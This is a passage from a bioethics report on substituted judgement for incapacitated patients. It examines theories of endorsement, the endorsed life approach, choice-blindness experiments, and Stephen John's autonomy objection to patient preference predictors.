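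Indeterminacy also affects how to read the accuracy studies. Broström argues that the researchers confuse preferences about hypothetical situations with hypothetical preferences. When a healthy woman says on a survey that she would refuse a ventilator, she is reporting what she wants now for an imagined illness. Substituted judgement depends on what she would want under other conditions, which he thinks should be favourable ones. He concludes that the studies have not shown surrogates to be bad at substituted judgement. *Empirical Fallacies in the Debate on Substituted Judgment* (Johansson and Broström, 2014) likewise concludes that three objections from empirical research give no reason to abandon the standard. This is right as far as it goes, but it is little comfort to Peter. Surrogates might predict informed and careful choices better than they predict survey answers, but someone would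 have to show that they do.

The indeterminacy also has limits. If a patient would refuse treatment under every plausible description of the imagined choice, as a committed Jehovah's Witness might refuse a transfusion, then the question of what she would choose has a definite enough answer. The problem arises for patients whose choice would change with the description. If a predictor reports 55% for such a patient, that figure doesn't distinguish her from someone whose firm preference is merely hard to detect.

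The defender can reply that people with no preference about a treatment still have values, and that surrogates should predict those values. A judge in England's Court of Protection, which decides cases about people who lack capacity, did something like this in 2026. *The Court of Protection, medical treatment, and challenges to received wisdom* (2026), a post on the legal blog Mental Capacity Law and Policy, describes the case of RFA, a 60-year-old woman in a minimally conscious state. The court had to decide whether to continue feeding her through a tube. She depended on others for nearly everything and could not communicate yes or no, but she recognised her husband and daughter, responded to music she liked, and seemed calm and free of pain.

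The patient's values were clear. She had been active, artistic and devoted to her family, above all to the daughter she conceived through IVF. But the judge, Mr Justice McKendrick, found it hard to establish what she would have wanted in her present condition, because people cannot reasonably foresee such a state. He saw a huge difference between a family remembering someone as a "fighter" and that person being content to live like this. So he asked whether she could ever recover a quality of life that she herself would value, and decided by "a fine margin" that the feeding should continue.

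The judge had to interpret RFA's values to decide the case. He treated her love for her daughter as a reason to keep her alive, since RFA could still recognise her. Someone else might have taken the same love as a reason to let RFA die, to spare her daughter years of hospital visits. Anyone who decides from a person's values has to say which of them bear on the choice and which option they support, so this reply does reintroduce reasons.

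### Children and people who never had capacity

The reply has less to support it when the person is a child. In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) discuss Hannah, a 12-year-old with heart failure who refuses a transplant that doctors think she needs to survive more than a few months. They base her on a real British girl who later accepted the transplant and said at 18 that she was glad she had changed her mind. They ask whether a version of the P4 for children could predict such changes.

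Children's values are still forming, so the system would have to predict those of a future adult. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that this could mean predicting what the adult would choose if she could return to the present, or whether she will be glad of what was done. These predictions can differ because the treatment itself may shape the adult's values. Someone who builds her identity around a decision may come to endorse it, whichever way it went. People might instead tend to regret whatever they chose. Doctors who forced the transplant on Hannah might have entrenched her opposition, while letting her refuse may have given her room to change her mind. If she had died before adulthood, there would have been no adult values to predict.

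Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that predictions of a child's future preferences cannot support substituted judgement in the sense used for adults, though they may help in judging the child's best interests. They think prediction is probably inappropriate for children who will never have capacity, because these children will not become autonomous people whose views could be predicted.

Courts faced the same difficulty long before anyone proposed predictors. Broström, drawing on a legal history by Harmon, traces substituted judgement to nineteenth-century English-language "lunacy" law. When relatives asked for a share of an incapacitated person's surplus income, courts asked whether that person would have given it if of sound mind. Courts later applied the test to people who had never been competent, for whom the only evidence was what a reasonable person would do. A defender of the preference-satisfaction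 view can reasonably concede that it does not apply to such people, but this means that a predictor's output for them would describe other people's preferences.

### Preferences people would disown

Sometimes a person has a definite preference but rejects it. Tom, an invented patient, is dependent on alcohol. Over ten years he has left hospital against medical advice eleven times to drink. When sober, he tells his sister that he hates this and wishes someone would make him stay. Now he has a serious infection, is too confused to decide, and keeps trying to leave. A model trained on his records would predict that he would leave if he had capacity. That prediction is probably true, so it would score as correct.

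A defender can say that only informed preferences count, meaning those the person would have if they knew the relevant facts and had thought about them calmly. This deals well with factual mistakes. If people want CPR because they greatly overestimate survival, researchers can tell them the real odds and ask again, without needing to know their reasons. But Tom knows what drinking does to him. The defender could add that a preference counts only if the person would still have it without any craving, but would then have to explain why we should imagine Tom without his craving but not a Jehovah's Witness without her faith, which may be just as powerful. The natural explanation is that Tom rejects his craving as a reason to leave, while she accepts her faith as a reason to refuse blood. This explanation uses an endorsement test, which asks whether the person would, on reflection, accept a consideration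 as a reason for the decision. The defender might instead say that Tom also has a preference not to act on his craving, and that this preference should take priority. But the craving may well be stronger, so the priority cannot be based on strength alone.

Fear is harder to classify. If Ruth had watched her sister die on a ventilator, she might dread one because she overestimates the risk, or because she knows what such a death is like. Information would correct only the overestimate. People may also fear those who are supposed to help them. *General comment No. 1* (2014), in which the United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets disability rights law, lists fear, threats and manipulation among the signs that a supporter is exerting undue influence. It also says that safeguards must respect the person's right to take risks and make mistakes. A decision-maker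 who protects Ruth from fear still has to work out whether the fear is distorting her judgement or is part of it.

Adaptation to deprivation causes the most trouble, because the person may not feel any conflict. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster examined how people stop wanting what they cannot have. For example, a woman who has spent decades in a neglectful institution and has learned to ask for nothing would turn down pain relief to avoid being a bother, even if she knew exactly how much it would help. A defender could ask what she would want if she had been treated decently all her life, but that imagined woman would be so different that it is unclear why the imagined woman's preferences should govern.

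Surrogates also cannot discount every preference that comes from adaptation. A man who loses the use of his legs and comes to enjoy a life he once thought unbearable has adapted too. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* warn against assuming that a person with a physical disability will not have a good quality of life. The difference between him and the woman from the institution may be what each would think on learning how their preferences formed. Asking about that brings in reasons again. But she might still stand by her preferences completely, which would be a problem for the endorsed-reasons view as well.

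### How the law words the duty

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires measures about legal capacity to respect a person's "rights, will and preferences". The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says that if nobody can determine an adult's will and preferences after significant efforts, decision-makers must use the "best interpretation" of them, not a judgement of best interests. On one natural reading, "will" refers to a person's settled commitments and "preferences" to what they want at the moment. Tom's will would then be to stay in hospital and his preference would be to leave, and the phrase alone would not determine which to follow.

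Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, notes that the committee has given little guidance on the new standard. He argues that accuracy alone doesn't make an interpretation the best one, because interpreting people changes them, in ways that can be supportive or abusive. If a daughter keeps telling her forgetful father that he has always hated fuss, he may come to refuse help he would otherwise have accepted. Her interpretation would then be accurate partly because she kept repeating it. A predictor that showed patients its results could have the same effect.

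Irish law uses similar wording. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, will and preferences before the Irish Supreme Court* (2026) reports a case about a young woman whom the court called Ava. Her solicitor took all his instructions from the official who managed her affairs, despite some evidence that Ava wanted something else. The Supreme Court held that the official must make sure, as far as possible, that someone finds out Ava's will and preferences and puts them before the court. The court must then give effect to them so far as practicable.

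England and Wales have kept the best interests standard. Donnelly (2016), in *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act*, argues that legislation there should give more weight to a person's will and preferences, but rejects the committee's demand to abolish all substitute decision-making. Section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* already requires the decision-maker to consider not only the person's wishes but also their feelings, beliefs and values, and any other factors the person would probably take into account if they could.

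The official notes give religious beliefs, cultural values and lifestyle choices as examples of beliefs and values, and emotional bonds and family obligations as examples of other factors. None of these automatically outweighs the rest, and they must be the patient's own. In *Aintree v James*, according to The National Archives, the Supreme Court corrected the Court of Appeal for asking what a reasonable patient would think.

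It is unclear where a prediction would fit among these considerations. A prediction that Ruth would probably accept the ventilator is not a record of any wish she had. Funer and Hempeler stress that such an inference differs in kind from a preference a patient has formed, reflected on and authorised for later use. Nor is the prediction one of her beliefs or values, though it may be indirect evidence of them. If it rested mainly on her being 79, it might also breach another part of section 4, which forbids basing a decision merely on age. By contrast, Peter could tell the doctors that his mother's first great-grandchild is due in the spring, which she would plainly have considered.

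## What makes a reason one the person would endorse?

Ruth would probably accept the coming great-grandchild as a reason to put her on the ventilator, but not the fact that she is 79. To explain the difference, the endorsed-reasons view needs an account of endorsement. Philosophers have worked on one since the early 1970s, mostly to understand free will or personal autonomy. They wanted to know what makes some of a person's desires more truly her own than others.

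Their accounts can disagree about a single patient. Suppose Joan, who is 72 and has failing kidneys, refuses dialysis because her daughter Claire would have to drive her to hospital three times a week. Joan would like to go on living, but she wants to act on her wish to spare Claire instead. She would tell a friend in the same position to accept the help, because she thinks families exist to look after each other, but she can't apply this to herself. For most of their marriage, her late husband sneered at her whenever she was ill and called her a drain on everyone. Joan knows her attitude comes from this and resents him for it, but she has no wish to become someone who lets others look after her.

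### Four accounts of endorsement

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move her to act. A therapist who wants to feel a craving for heroin so that he can understand his patients has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

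Frankfurt compared three addicts who all take the drug. The unwilling addict wants both to take it and to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he gives in, he can truthfully say that the force moving him is not his own. Tom, who hates his drinking when sober, is much like him. Another addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. The third is delighted to be an addict and takes the drug of his own free will, even though he could not stop. On this account, Joan's wish to spare Claire is her own because she wants to be moved by it.

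The obvious objection is that a second-order desire is still only a desire. If Joan's wish to live must be endorsed by a higher-order desire, that desire seems to need endorsement too, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that a person can commit herself so decisively to a desire that the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no further question. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson found this arbitrary. Higher-order desires only add more competing desires to a conflict, and a person might not care which of those wins either. If the decisive commitment is what matters, the ranking of desires is unnecessary.

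Watson distinguished wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing any value in doing so. People can also value what they want but want it more strongly than they think it deserves. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends she would put forward, in a calm and honest moment, as making for a good and defensible life. This limits the regress, because she can reject some of her values only by relying on others, so she can never set them all aside at once.

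Desires that come from upbringing are not automatically values. Watson's example is someone raised to think divorce is always wrong, who still recoils from it even when they no longer see any justification for staying married. Joan's reluctance to let others look after her seems similar. She wants it to determine what she does, but she doesn't defend it when she thinks about what families are for.

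Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin who wrote about dementia) added a condition, which he called procedural independence, on how people come to identify with their desires. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) says a person is autonomous only when he identifies with the influences that motivate him and this identification meets certain procedural constraints. The condition rules out influences that make the process of identifying "in some way alien to the individual" (Dworkin, quoted in Vice 1999, *Personal Autonomy*). Hypnosis and manipulation are standard examples. Joan identifies with her wish to spare Claire, but she probably fails this condition because decades of contempt taught her to identify with it.

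John Christman's account also concerns a desire's history, but lets the person judge that history herself. She reflects on the desire, or imagines doing so, across a variety of circumstances and in light of how she came to have it. The desire is authentic if she would not feel alienated from it. To be alienated, she would have to repudiate the desire deeply, not just mildly disapprove of it, as Carter (2022) summarises the view in *Advance Directives*. Joan already knows how she came by her attitude and doesn't want to be rid of it, so it passes Christman's test.

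| Account | What it asks about Joan's wish to spare Claire | Is the wish her own? |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Does she want this wish to be the one that moves her? | Yes |
| Watson | Would she calmly defend it as part of a good life? | No |
| Dworkin | Does she identify with it, without influences that distort how she identifies? | Probably not |
| Christman | Would she refrain from repudiating it, knowing how she came by it? | Yes |

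The disagreement between Watson and Christman matters most in practice. Watson requires Joan to think well of her attitude, while Christman requires only that she doesn't reject it. Many ordinary attitudes meet Christman's condition but not Watson's, since people live comfortably with habits of feeling they don't think well of.

If Joan had a kind husband and sincerely believed that the old should not take up the time of the young, all four accounts would count her wish as her own. As long as she has capacity, her doctors must accept her refusal whichever account is right. The disagreement between the accounts becomes urgent if she loses capacity and Claire has to decide.

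### The endorsement test as a procedure

A surrogate can apply the endorsement test in four steps:

1. Name the consideration. For Joan, it is that dialysis would cost Claire three days of driving a week.
2. State the decision it supports, which is to refuse dialysis. The same consideration can support opposite decisions, as it could for RFA, whose love for her daughter might have been a reason to keep feeding her or a reason to stop.
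3. Fix the conditions of reflection. These include what the person knows, what state of mind she is in, and which period of her life supplies her values.
4. Ask whether, under those conditions, she would accept the consideration as a reason for that decision.

The third step can change the answer without any dispute about values. If Joan doesn't know that the hospital runs a minibus for dialysis patients, a better-informed Joan would no longer think dialysis takes up Claire's week. This step can also show how the accounts differ, since Christman's conditions include knowing how the attitude arose, while Watson's require calm and honesty with oneself.

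A yes at the fourth step means the consideration counts, but it doesn't settle the matter. Joan could accept the burden on Claire as a reason to refuse dialysis and still think another five years with her grandchildren outweighed it. Sometimes there may be no answer, because the person never thought about anything similar and nothing in her life suggests one.

Not everyone thinks doctors should use such a test. *The Need for Authenticity-Based Autonomy in Medical Ethics* (White, 2017) discusses the 1986 account of Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, who reject authenticity as a condition of autonomous action because they think it demands too much. People make deliberate choices that are out of character, and their choice of a sandwich or a washing powder may have nothing to do with their deeper values. Faden and Beauchamp hold that a choice is autonomous if the person intends it, substantially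 understands it, and is substantially free of control by others.

White agrees about sandwiches, but argues that authenticity can protect patients when the stakes are high. Doctors tend to question patients' competence when patients disagree with them, and may take an unwelcome choice as proof that the patient hasn't understood. Comparing the choice with the patient's enduring values gives assessors a basis for judgment other than their own opinion of the choice. White proposes using those values to help judge whether the patient has understood and appreciated her situation, not as an extra test of authenticity that she must pass. This seems right for patients like Joan. Someone who can decide for herself needs no endorsed reason to refuse treatment, but a surrogate deciding for a patient needs some source of reasons.

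### Endorsing a preference, a reason or a piece of evidence

People can endorse at least three different things, and the word "endorse" easily hides the change from one to another.

Frankfurt wrote about endorsing a preference, which means wanting to have it or wanting it to move one to act. Tom prefers to leave hospital and drink, but does not endorse that preference.

A person endorses a reason for a choice when they accept that it counts in favour of that choice. They can accept one reason for a preference and reject another. Carter discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student and described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. Carter imagines that before her illness Margo signed an order refusing CPR and gave two reasons: she did not want to live with dementia any longer than necessary, and she did not want a violent procedure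 that would probably fail once she was frail. Her present contentment undermines only the first reason. Nothing suggests that she has become more willing to take risks or suffer pain, so Carter would still follow the order. Carter could not have reached this conclusion from a record that showed only her refusal.

A person can also endorse, or object to, the use of a fact as evidence. Suppose people who live far from a dialysis unit refuse dialysis more often. Joan may not think of her postcode as a reason for anything, but she might not mind her doctors using it to guess what she wants, just as she doesn't mind a bookshop guessing from her past purchases. She could also accept something as a reason but object to its use as evidence. Her diary might state exactly why she would refuse treatment, but she might be horrified to learn that anyone had read it.

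In this report, a predictor input is a fact used as evidence of what someone prefers, whether or not she would treat it as a reason. She can therefore reject an input as a reason for her decision without objecting to its use as evidence. This distinction bears on the philosopher Stephen John's argument that preference predictors fail to respect autonomy.

### Actual and hypothetical endorsement

Endorsement is actual when the person has considered something and accepted it, and hypothetical when she would accept it if she considered it. Actual endorsement has more obvious authority, since it is something the person did. But it may rest on a mistake, as Joan's does if she doesn't know about the minibus. It is also rare, because people seldom stop to approve of their reasons. Frankfurt accepted that people can live in line with their higher-order desires without deliberate thought, and Christman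 does not require that the person actually reflect.

Hypothetical endorsement can stand in when actual endorsement is missing, but it carries less weight. If Ruth would have lent Peter her car, that may excuse him for taking it in an emergency, but she still hasn't lent it to him. A claim about what she would accept also depends on the conditions in the third step of the test, and a surrogate who can choose those conditions freely can reach nearly any answer he wants.

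If an incapacitated patient ever endorsed treatment on the basis of her settled values, she did so before she lost capacity. A surrogate can look for evidence of this in what she said about her habits, fears and regrets. If there is none, the surrogate must work out what she would have said.

### Deciding by the life the patient valued

Substituted judgement usually means asking what the patient would have chosen. In *Clarifying substituted judgement*, Phillips and Wendler (2014) propose instead that surrogates choose the option that best promotes the life the patient valued for herself, including the influence she wanted to have on other people's lives. They call this the endorsed life approach.

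Phillips and Wendler's best example is a patient who always refused injections and now, unable to decide, needs intravenous antibiotics. If she refused because of a religious view that invasive procedures violate something sacred, her surrogate has a strong reason to decline the antibiotics. But if she refused out of a fear of needles that she thought baseless, regretted, and could never overcome, Phillips and Wendler think it would not respect her to refuse on her behalf merely because she could not bring herself to accept. She would have refused in both cases, so even a perfect prediction of her choice would not be enough for the surrogate to decide.

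They make the same argument about patients who misjudge probabilities. A surrogate does not honour a patient by misunderstanding the risks of an operation just because the patient would have.

The theory behind this separates two kinds of respect. Respect for liberty means not interfering with a person's choices, whatever she bases them on. Respect for autonomy in a wider sense also means helping her life follow her own values and plans. Phillips and Wendler imagine a man left unconscious by a car accident, who gave no instructions. Doctors who abandoned him on a trolley in the hallway would neither violate nor respect his liberty, because he has no choice for them to interfere with or respect. They can still treat him in line with the life he valued, which gives him a kind of indirect control. In the terms introduced earlier, the approach serves his authenticity but cannot serve his sovereignty.

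If the patient's values changed while she had capacity, the surrogate should follow the later ones. The family's interests should count to the extent that the patient cared about them. There may be no single right answer, because two treatments can fit the patient's values equally well. This may relieve a surrogate who thinks she must find one. Phillips and Wendler point out that once someone can no longer choose her socks, predicting which pair she would have picked does her no good.

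The approach resembles an earlier one by Daniel Brudney, who wanted surrogates to continue the patient's authentic life. Phillips and Wendler took him to mean the life the patient had actually led. They objected by describing a man who loved his family but became angry with them whenever he had to make medical decisions. He would ignore their interests, then regret it and apologise. A surrogate who continued this pattern would ignore the family's interests again, which the man would have hated.

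Phillips and Wendler answered responses from other ethicists in *Clarifying and defending the endorsed life approach to surrogate decision-making*. Rebecca Dresser and Ho Mun Chan thought the approach barely differed from substituted judgement as thoughtful surrogates already practise it. Phillips and Wendler largely agreed, and said they wanted to explain why "What would she choose?" is usually a good question and to identify when it misleads. Dresser also suggested that the way a person lived is the most genuine sign of her values. They replied that it is good evidence, but that other evidence, such as the angry man's apologies, can outweigh it. The life someone led may be easier to establish than the life she valued, but that does not make it more important.

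Daniel and Lois Sulmasy claimed that Phillips and Wendler's approach was essentially the same as theirs, which asks surrogates to apply the patient's "authentic values and real interests". Phillips and Wendler answered that this depends on whether a person's interests consist only in what she values. If a young Jehovah's Witness has an interest in living another 50 years, whether or not he thinks those years are worth accepting a transfusion for, the two approaches can recommend different treatments. The Sulmasys also objected to still asking surrogates what the patient would choose, since that question sometimes leads to the wrong decision. Phillips and Wendler defended it as a rule of thumb and said they would give it up if research showed that another question worked better.

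More recently, Sim and Wrigley (2026), in *Proxy consent to clinical research participation*, assessed the approach for decisions about enrolling patients in research. They see an advantage in letting a surrogate use evidence from the patient's whole life, without having to find a past statement about clinical trials. But they object that the approach relies largely on a single moral value, and they would have surrogates also weigh the patient's welfare and the benefit to society. Phillips and Wendler had already conceded that autonomy is not the only value, so this objection counts against treating the endorsed life as a complete guide to what to do, but not against using it to interpret substituted judgement.

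A more serious problem is that the examples are easy. The woman who is afraid of needles doesn't want her fear to move her, doesn't identify with it, sees nothing in its favour, and would like to be rid of it, so all four accounts of endorsement agree that the fear is not her own. Joan's case is harder. If she becomes unconscious, Claire will have to decide whether her mother valued a life in which families look after each other or one in which she herself never needed looking after. The evidence supports both, and the phrase "the life she valued" is ambiguous on the same point that Watson and Christman disagree about.

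Phillips and Wendler also say that their approach avoids counterfactuals because it relies on values the patient actually held. This is true when the patient made her attitude clear. But if the woman who avoided needles never told anyone why, her surrogate has to ask what she would have said about it, and so again relies on hypothetical endorsement.

Brudney has since treated authenticity as a matter of degree. Bioethics Today's *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* describes his four measures: how unified the patient's values were over time, how unified they were at any one time, how far she had affirmed them on reflection, and how committed she was to them. The more authentic her values, the more weight a surrogate should presumably give to what she would have chosen. Joan might score high on commitment but low on reflective affirmation. That would give Claire more room to consider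 her mother's welfare, though it wouldn't tell her what to do.

### When someone else has produced the endorsement

The woman from the neglectful institution, who learned to ask for nothing, might pass the endorsement test, because she might sincerely accept that not being a bother is a reason to go without pain relief.

Dworkin's procedural independence is meant to handle such cases, but it is hard to define without circularity. Everyone gets their values from parents, schools and neighbours rather than choosing them from scratch. Saying that some of these influences make a person's identification alien to her relies on the very idea the theory was supposed to explain. Vice also argues that some people can meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still lack autonomy.

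Christman does not have to list the bad influences, because the person herself decides whether her history alienates her. But thorough manipulation would also shape how she reacts to learning about it. Christman therefore requires that she be able to reflect "without constriction, pathology, or manipulation", as Carter quotes him. This requirement covers the case of the woman from the institution, but someone else now has to judge whether her reflection is free enough, and that person may be the doctor who disagrees with her. White's safeguard of comparing the decision with her enduring values does not help when the institution formed those values.

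If she is conscious, staff could treat her decently for a few months, offer pain relief without making her ask, and see whether she still turns it down. That would be better than theorising about her. If she is unconscious and nobody knows more about her, her surrogate should probably give little weight to her apparent endorsement and relieve the pain because pain is bad for her. This means accepting that endorsement does not settle every case.

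### Idealising until the person disappears

The conditions of reflection can also change the person too much, because each improvement that removes an error may also remove something that makes her who she is. With complete information, perfect calm and freedom from her husband's influence, Joan may well accept dialysis, but removing his influence also means imagining her in a different marriage.

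Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, a woman with dementia, had signed a directive before her illness refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed it. Margo can no longer reflect on whether she accepts the directive, so Carter would have the decision-maker reflect for her. The decision-maker could imagine Margo as she was before the illness, who would stand by the directive, or Margo as she is now, with only the ability to reflect added. Carter chooses the present-day Margo because the earlier one did not know what her life with dementia would be like. Margo's steady contentment now suggests that she would reject the directive.

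A critic might say that if Margo could reflect, she would also start to worry about the shape of her life as a whole, and might then side with the directive. Carter replies that nothing in Margo's present behaviour shows such a worry, and that since she will never recover, there is no point in asking what she would think in circumstances that cannot occur. Carter treats temporary conditions differently, and would discount a delirious Jehovah's Witness's plea for a transfusion because the patient would probably repudiate it once the delirium passed.

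Carter's rule is to imagine away temporary disturbances and leave permanent changes in place. This limits idealisation, but permanence seems to be the wrong test, because whether an attitude is a person's own should not depend on whether doctors can reverse it. Suppose a brain injury leaves a devoted father permanently indifferent to his children. The rule seems to make his indifference authentic because he will never recover, but if doctors found a cure, the same indifference would become a disturbance to imagine away.

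A more modest approach would correct only what the person herself considered a fault. The woman with the needle phobia called her fear baseless, and Tom says when sober that he hates his craving, so a surrogate can set both aside on the patient's authority. Joan never called her pride a fault, so Claire should correct her mother's mistake about the minibus but leave the pride alone. This approach keeps the imagined person recognisable, but it also leaves in place some attitudes that other people had no right to give her.

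### Do people know their own reasons?

Even a sincere statement of reasons can be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the pair furthest to the right and 12% the pair furthest to the left. When Nisbett and Wilson asked why, the shoppers talked about qualities such as the knit. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

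The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) dispute what the stockings study shows. Shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and tended to favour the latest pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. If so, they may have been right that they were judging quality, and position would have mattered only because it set the order in which they compared the pairs.

The endorsement test concerns what a person would accept as a reason, not what caused her choice, so the result damages it less than it first seems to. A shopper who denies that position mattered has shown quite clearly that she would not endorse it as a reason. The experiment is a bigger problem for inferring a person's reasons from her choices, since 100 choices of the right-hand pair would suggest a value she doesn't hold.

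Research on choice blindness is more troubling. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers included those that participants later said they had suspected. Many of those who missed a switch explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the face they had rejected had.

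People may not have paid much attention to which of two strangers was prettier, since little depends on it. But Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg found something similar with moral opinions in 2012. They had 160 people rate statements on a paper survey, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of them. When the participants read their answers back, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it.

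In two experiments with 140 and 232 people, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) altered participants' answers to questions about political issues. In the first, participants corrected only about half of the alterations. Their attitudes moved towards the false answers and were still different a week later. The shift was considerably larger among people who had also given arguments for the position. The second experiment had the same results. Asking someone for her reasons can therefore help create the endorsement it was meant to find.

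Better questioning seems to help. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an expert interviewer first helped the participant describe in detail how she had made the choice. With this help, participants detected 80% of the switches. So people may often have access to how they decided, but need time and skilled help to use it, which a hurried conversation on a ward is unlikely to provide.

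None of these experiments involved a decision like Joan's, which she has had months to think about and which could affect whether she lives or dies. People probably know more about their reasons for such decisions than about why they liked a face. Still, the findings are a reason for surrogates to distrust a single explanation given on request, and a language model might learn to state a person's reasons from explanations of this kind. Reasons that someone returned to over the years, with different people and when acting on them meant giving something up, are better evidence. If Ruth has been knitting for the baby since the autumn and has turned down a holiday to be home for the birth, Peter can rely on that more than on anything she once ticked on a form.

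## Must a predictor use only facts the person would count as reasons?

Ruth would not count being 79 as a reason for or against a ventilator. A patient preference predictor would still use her age, because age helps predict what people say they want. Stephen John argued in 2014 that relying on such facts fails to respect a patient's autonomy, and he restated the argument in a 2018 commentary on Nathaniel Sharadin's work. If he is right, using a predictor could wrong patients even if it were more accurate than every relative.

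### John's argument

The 2018 version runs roughly as follows:

1. A person can act autonomously on a preference that has causes outside her control, so long as she endorses the preference.
2. Respecting her autonomy therefore means using categories she would endorse when working out what she wants.
3. Most predictors will use some categories she would endorse and some she would not.
4. So deciding by such a predictor fails to respect her autonomy fully, even when the prediction is correct.

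John gives the example of Jane, who grew up among churchgoers. Her upbringing shaped many of her preferences, including some about life and death. Later she thought hard about her religion and decided that it was true. Even if she admits that she would not hold this belief without her upbringing, she can still act on it autonomously.

Suppose an algorithm uses Jane's religious upbringing to correctly predict what she would want in a complicated medical situation she has never considered. John sees nothing disrespectful in this, and imagines that Jane might even use the algorithm herself to find out what she thinks. But another algorithm might make the same correct prediction from her age, which is never how Jane thinks of herself. John thinks that using this algorithm would not respect her autonomy, because it does not "mesh" with how she understands herself.

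E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler defended the PPP against John and other critics in 2022. They describe Jane's opposite, a nominal Catholic active in the American Association of Retired Persons who might count her age, but not her religion, as a reason for choosing a treatment. John's principle would therefore require a separate list of acceptable inputs for each patient, and a single model for everyone could not suit both women.

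According to John, the principle explains why many people would rather have a sister or husband decide for them than a more accurate predictor. A relative at least tries to think in terms the patient would use. He compares this to choosing a birthday present. Amazon may be more likely than his son to work out what he wants, but he might still prefer his son to choose by trying to think as he does, instead of deferring to Amazon's Alexa, because even a wrong choice would then be made for the right reasons.

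John's 2018 argument allows a predictor's accuracy to outweigh its reliance on categories the patient does not endorse, so he does not conclude that hospitals should reject predictors. He accepts that deferring to Alexa would have some benefit if it produced the present he truly wanted. Likewise, giving patients the treatment they prefer is one important part of respecting their autonomy, so there may be good autonomy-based reasons to use even a predictor that relies on such categories. He thinks predictors make people uneasy because one part of respect for autonomy conflicts with another. In their 2024 paper on the P4, Earp and colleagues describe a much stronger version of the view, on which decisions should rest only on the reasons, values and evidence that the patient took, or would have taken, into account.

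### From endorsing a preference to endorsing a category

The argument's first step is hard to deny. Everyone's preferences have causes, and none of the main accounts of endorsement requires otherwise. But the second step does not follow from the first. Whether Jane endorses her preference depends on her own attitude towards it, not on how somebody else found out about it.

Earp and colleagues describe a surrogate who remembers from a recent conversation what the patient would want, but never learned why. They use the case against a slightly different objection, but it helps here too. If the surrogate passes this on and the doctors act on it, few people would complain that anyone had failed to respect the patient, even though the surrogate used none of her reasons. A defender of John could answer that the patient would at least endorse the use of her own words as evidence. That seems true,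 but this reply no longer requires the surrogate to use her reasons, only evidence she would accept.

Categories are also too coarse for John's purpose. Jane counts her faith as a reason, but a statistical model would base its prediction on how people with a similar upbringing answered a survey, not on what her faith teaches. Perhaps most of them asked for every available treatment, while Jane thinks her faith means accepting death when it comes. The model would then use a category she endorses to support a decision she thinks goes against her faith. So even if she approved every input, the prediction might not follow her reasons.

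Deleting age from the model would not remove its influence either. Older people are more likely to be widowed and retired and to take several medicines, so the model would use these facts partly as substitutes for age. Jane might well count being a widow as a reason, but the model would still use it partly to estimate her age. John could therefore make his third step stronger, since almost any useful predictor will rely on connections the patient would not recognise. If his second step were sound, nearly all useful predictors would fail to fully respect the patient.

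### Evidence for a preference, reasons for a treatment

Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler reply that John treats a predictor's inputs as if they were reasons. Suppose people born in the American Midwest are less likely than people born in the Northeast to want aggressive treatment at the end of life. The PPP would use a Midwestern birthplace as evidence that the patient does not want such treatment, not as a reason to withhold it. Birthplace need not cause the preference. It might correlate with something harder to measure, such as a reluctance to burden other people that is more common in some regions.

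This part of the reply is correct, and it applies to the surrogate as well as to the software. If someone asks a surrogate why she chose comfort care, she can say that the patient would probably have wanted it, and most patients would accept that as a reason. She uses the patient's birthplace only as evidence of what the patient would have wanted.

John could say that the evidence matters too, so the three authors add an argument about what autonomy covers. An incapacitated patient has no decision of her own for a predictor to interfere with. Others can still help keep her life in line with her values, but only what she does and what happens to her count as part of that life, as with Parfit's stranger on the train. The authors argue that the ventilator happens to her while the surrogate's reasons for choosing it do not, because the treatment affects her the same way whatever the reasons.

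A decision-maker's reasons can be part of what happens to a person. Suppose two hospitals each withhold a ventilator from a 79-year-old woman who would have refused it. Doctors at the first withhold it because they believe she would have refused. Doctors at the second never ask what she would want, because they think people her age are not worth the bed. Both women receive the same care, but the second hospital has discriminated against its patient, and discrimination is surely something that happens to a person.

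The example does not help John, though, because the second hospital wrongs its patient by treating her age as a reason to withhold the ventilator. If its doctors had used her age as one piece of evidence about what she wanted, and then done what they thought she wanted, the complaint would be much weaker. We can therefore defend predictors by distinguishing evidence from reasons, without the doubtful claim that a surrogate's reasons never enter the patient's life. In practice, a doctor who already thinks old people should not have ventilators may use the software's prediction to justify that view.

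### Tilquin's birthplace

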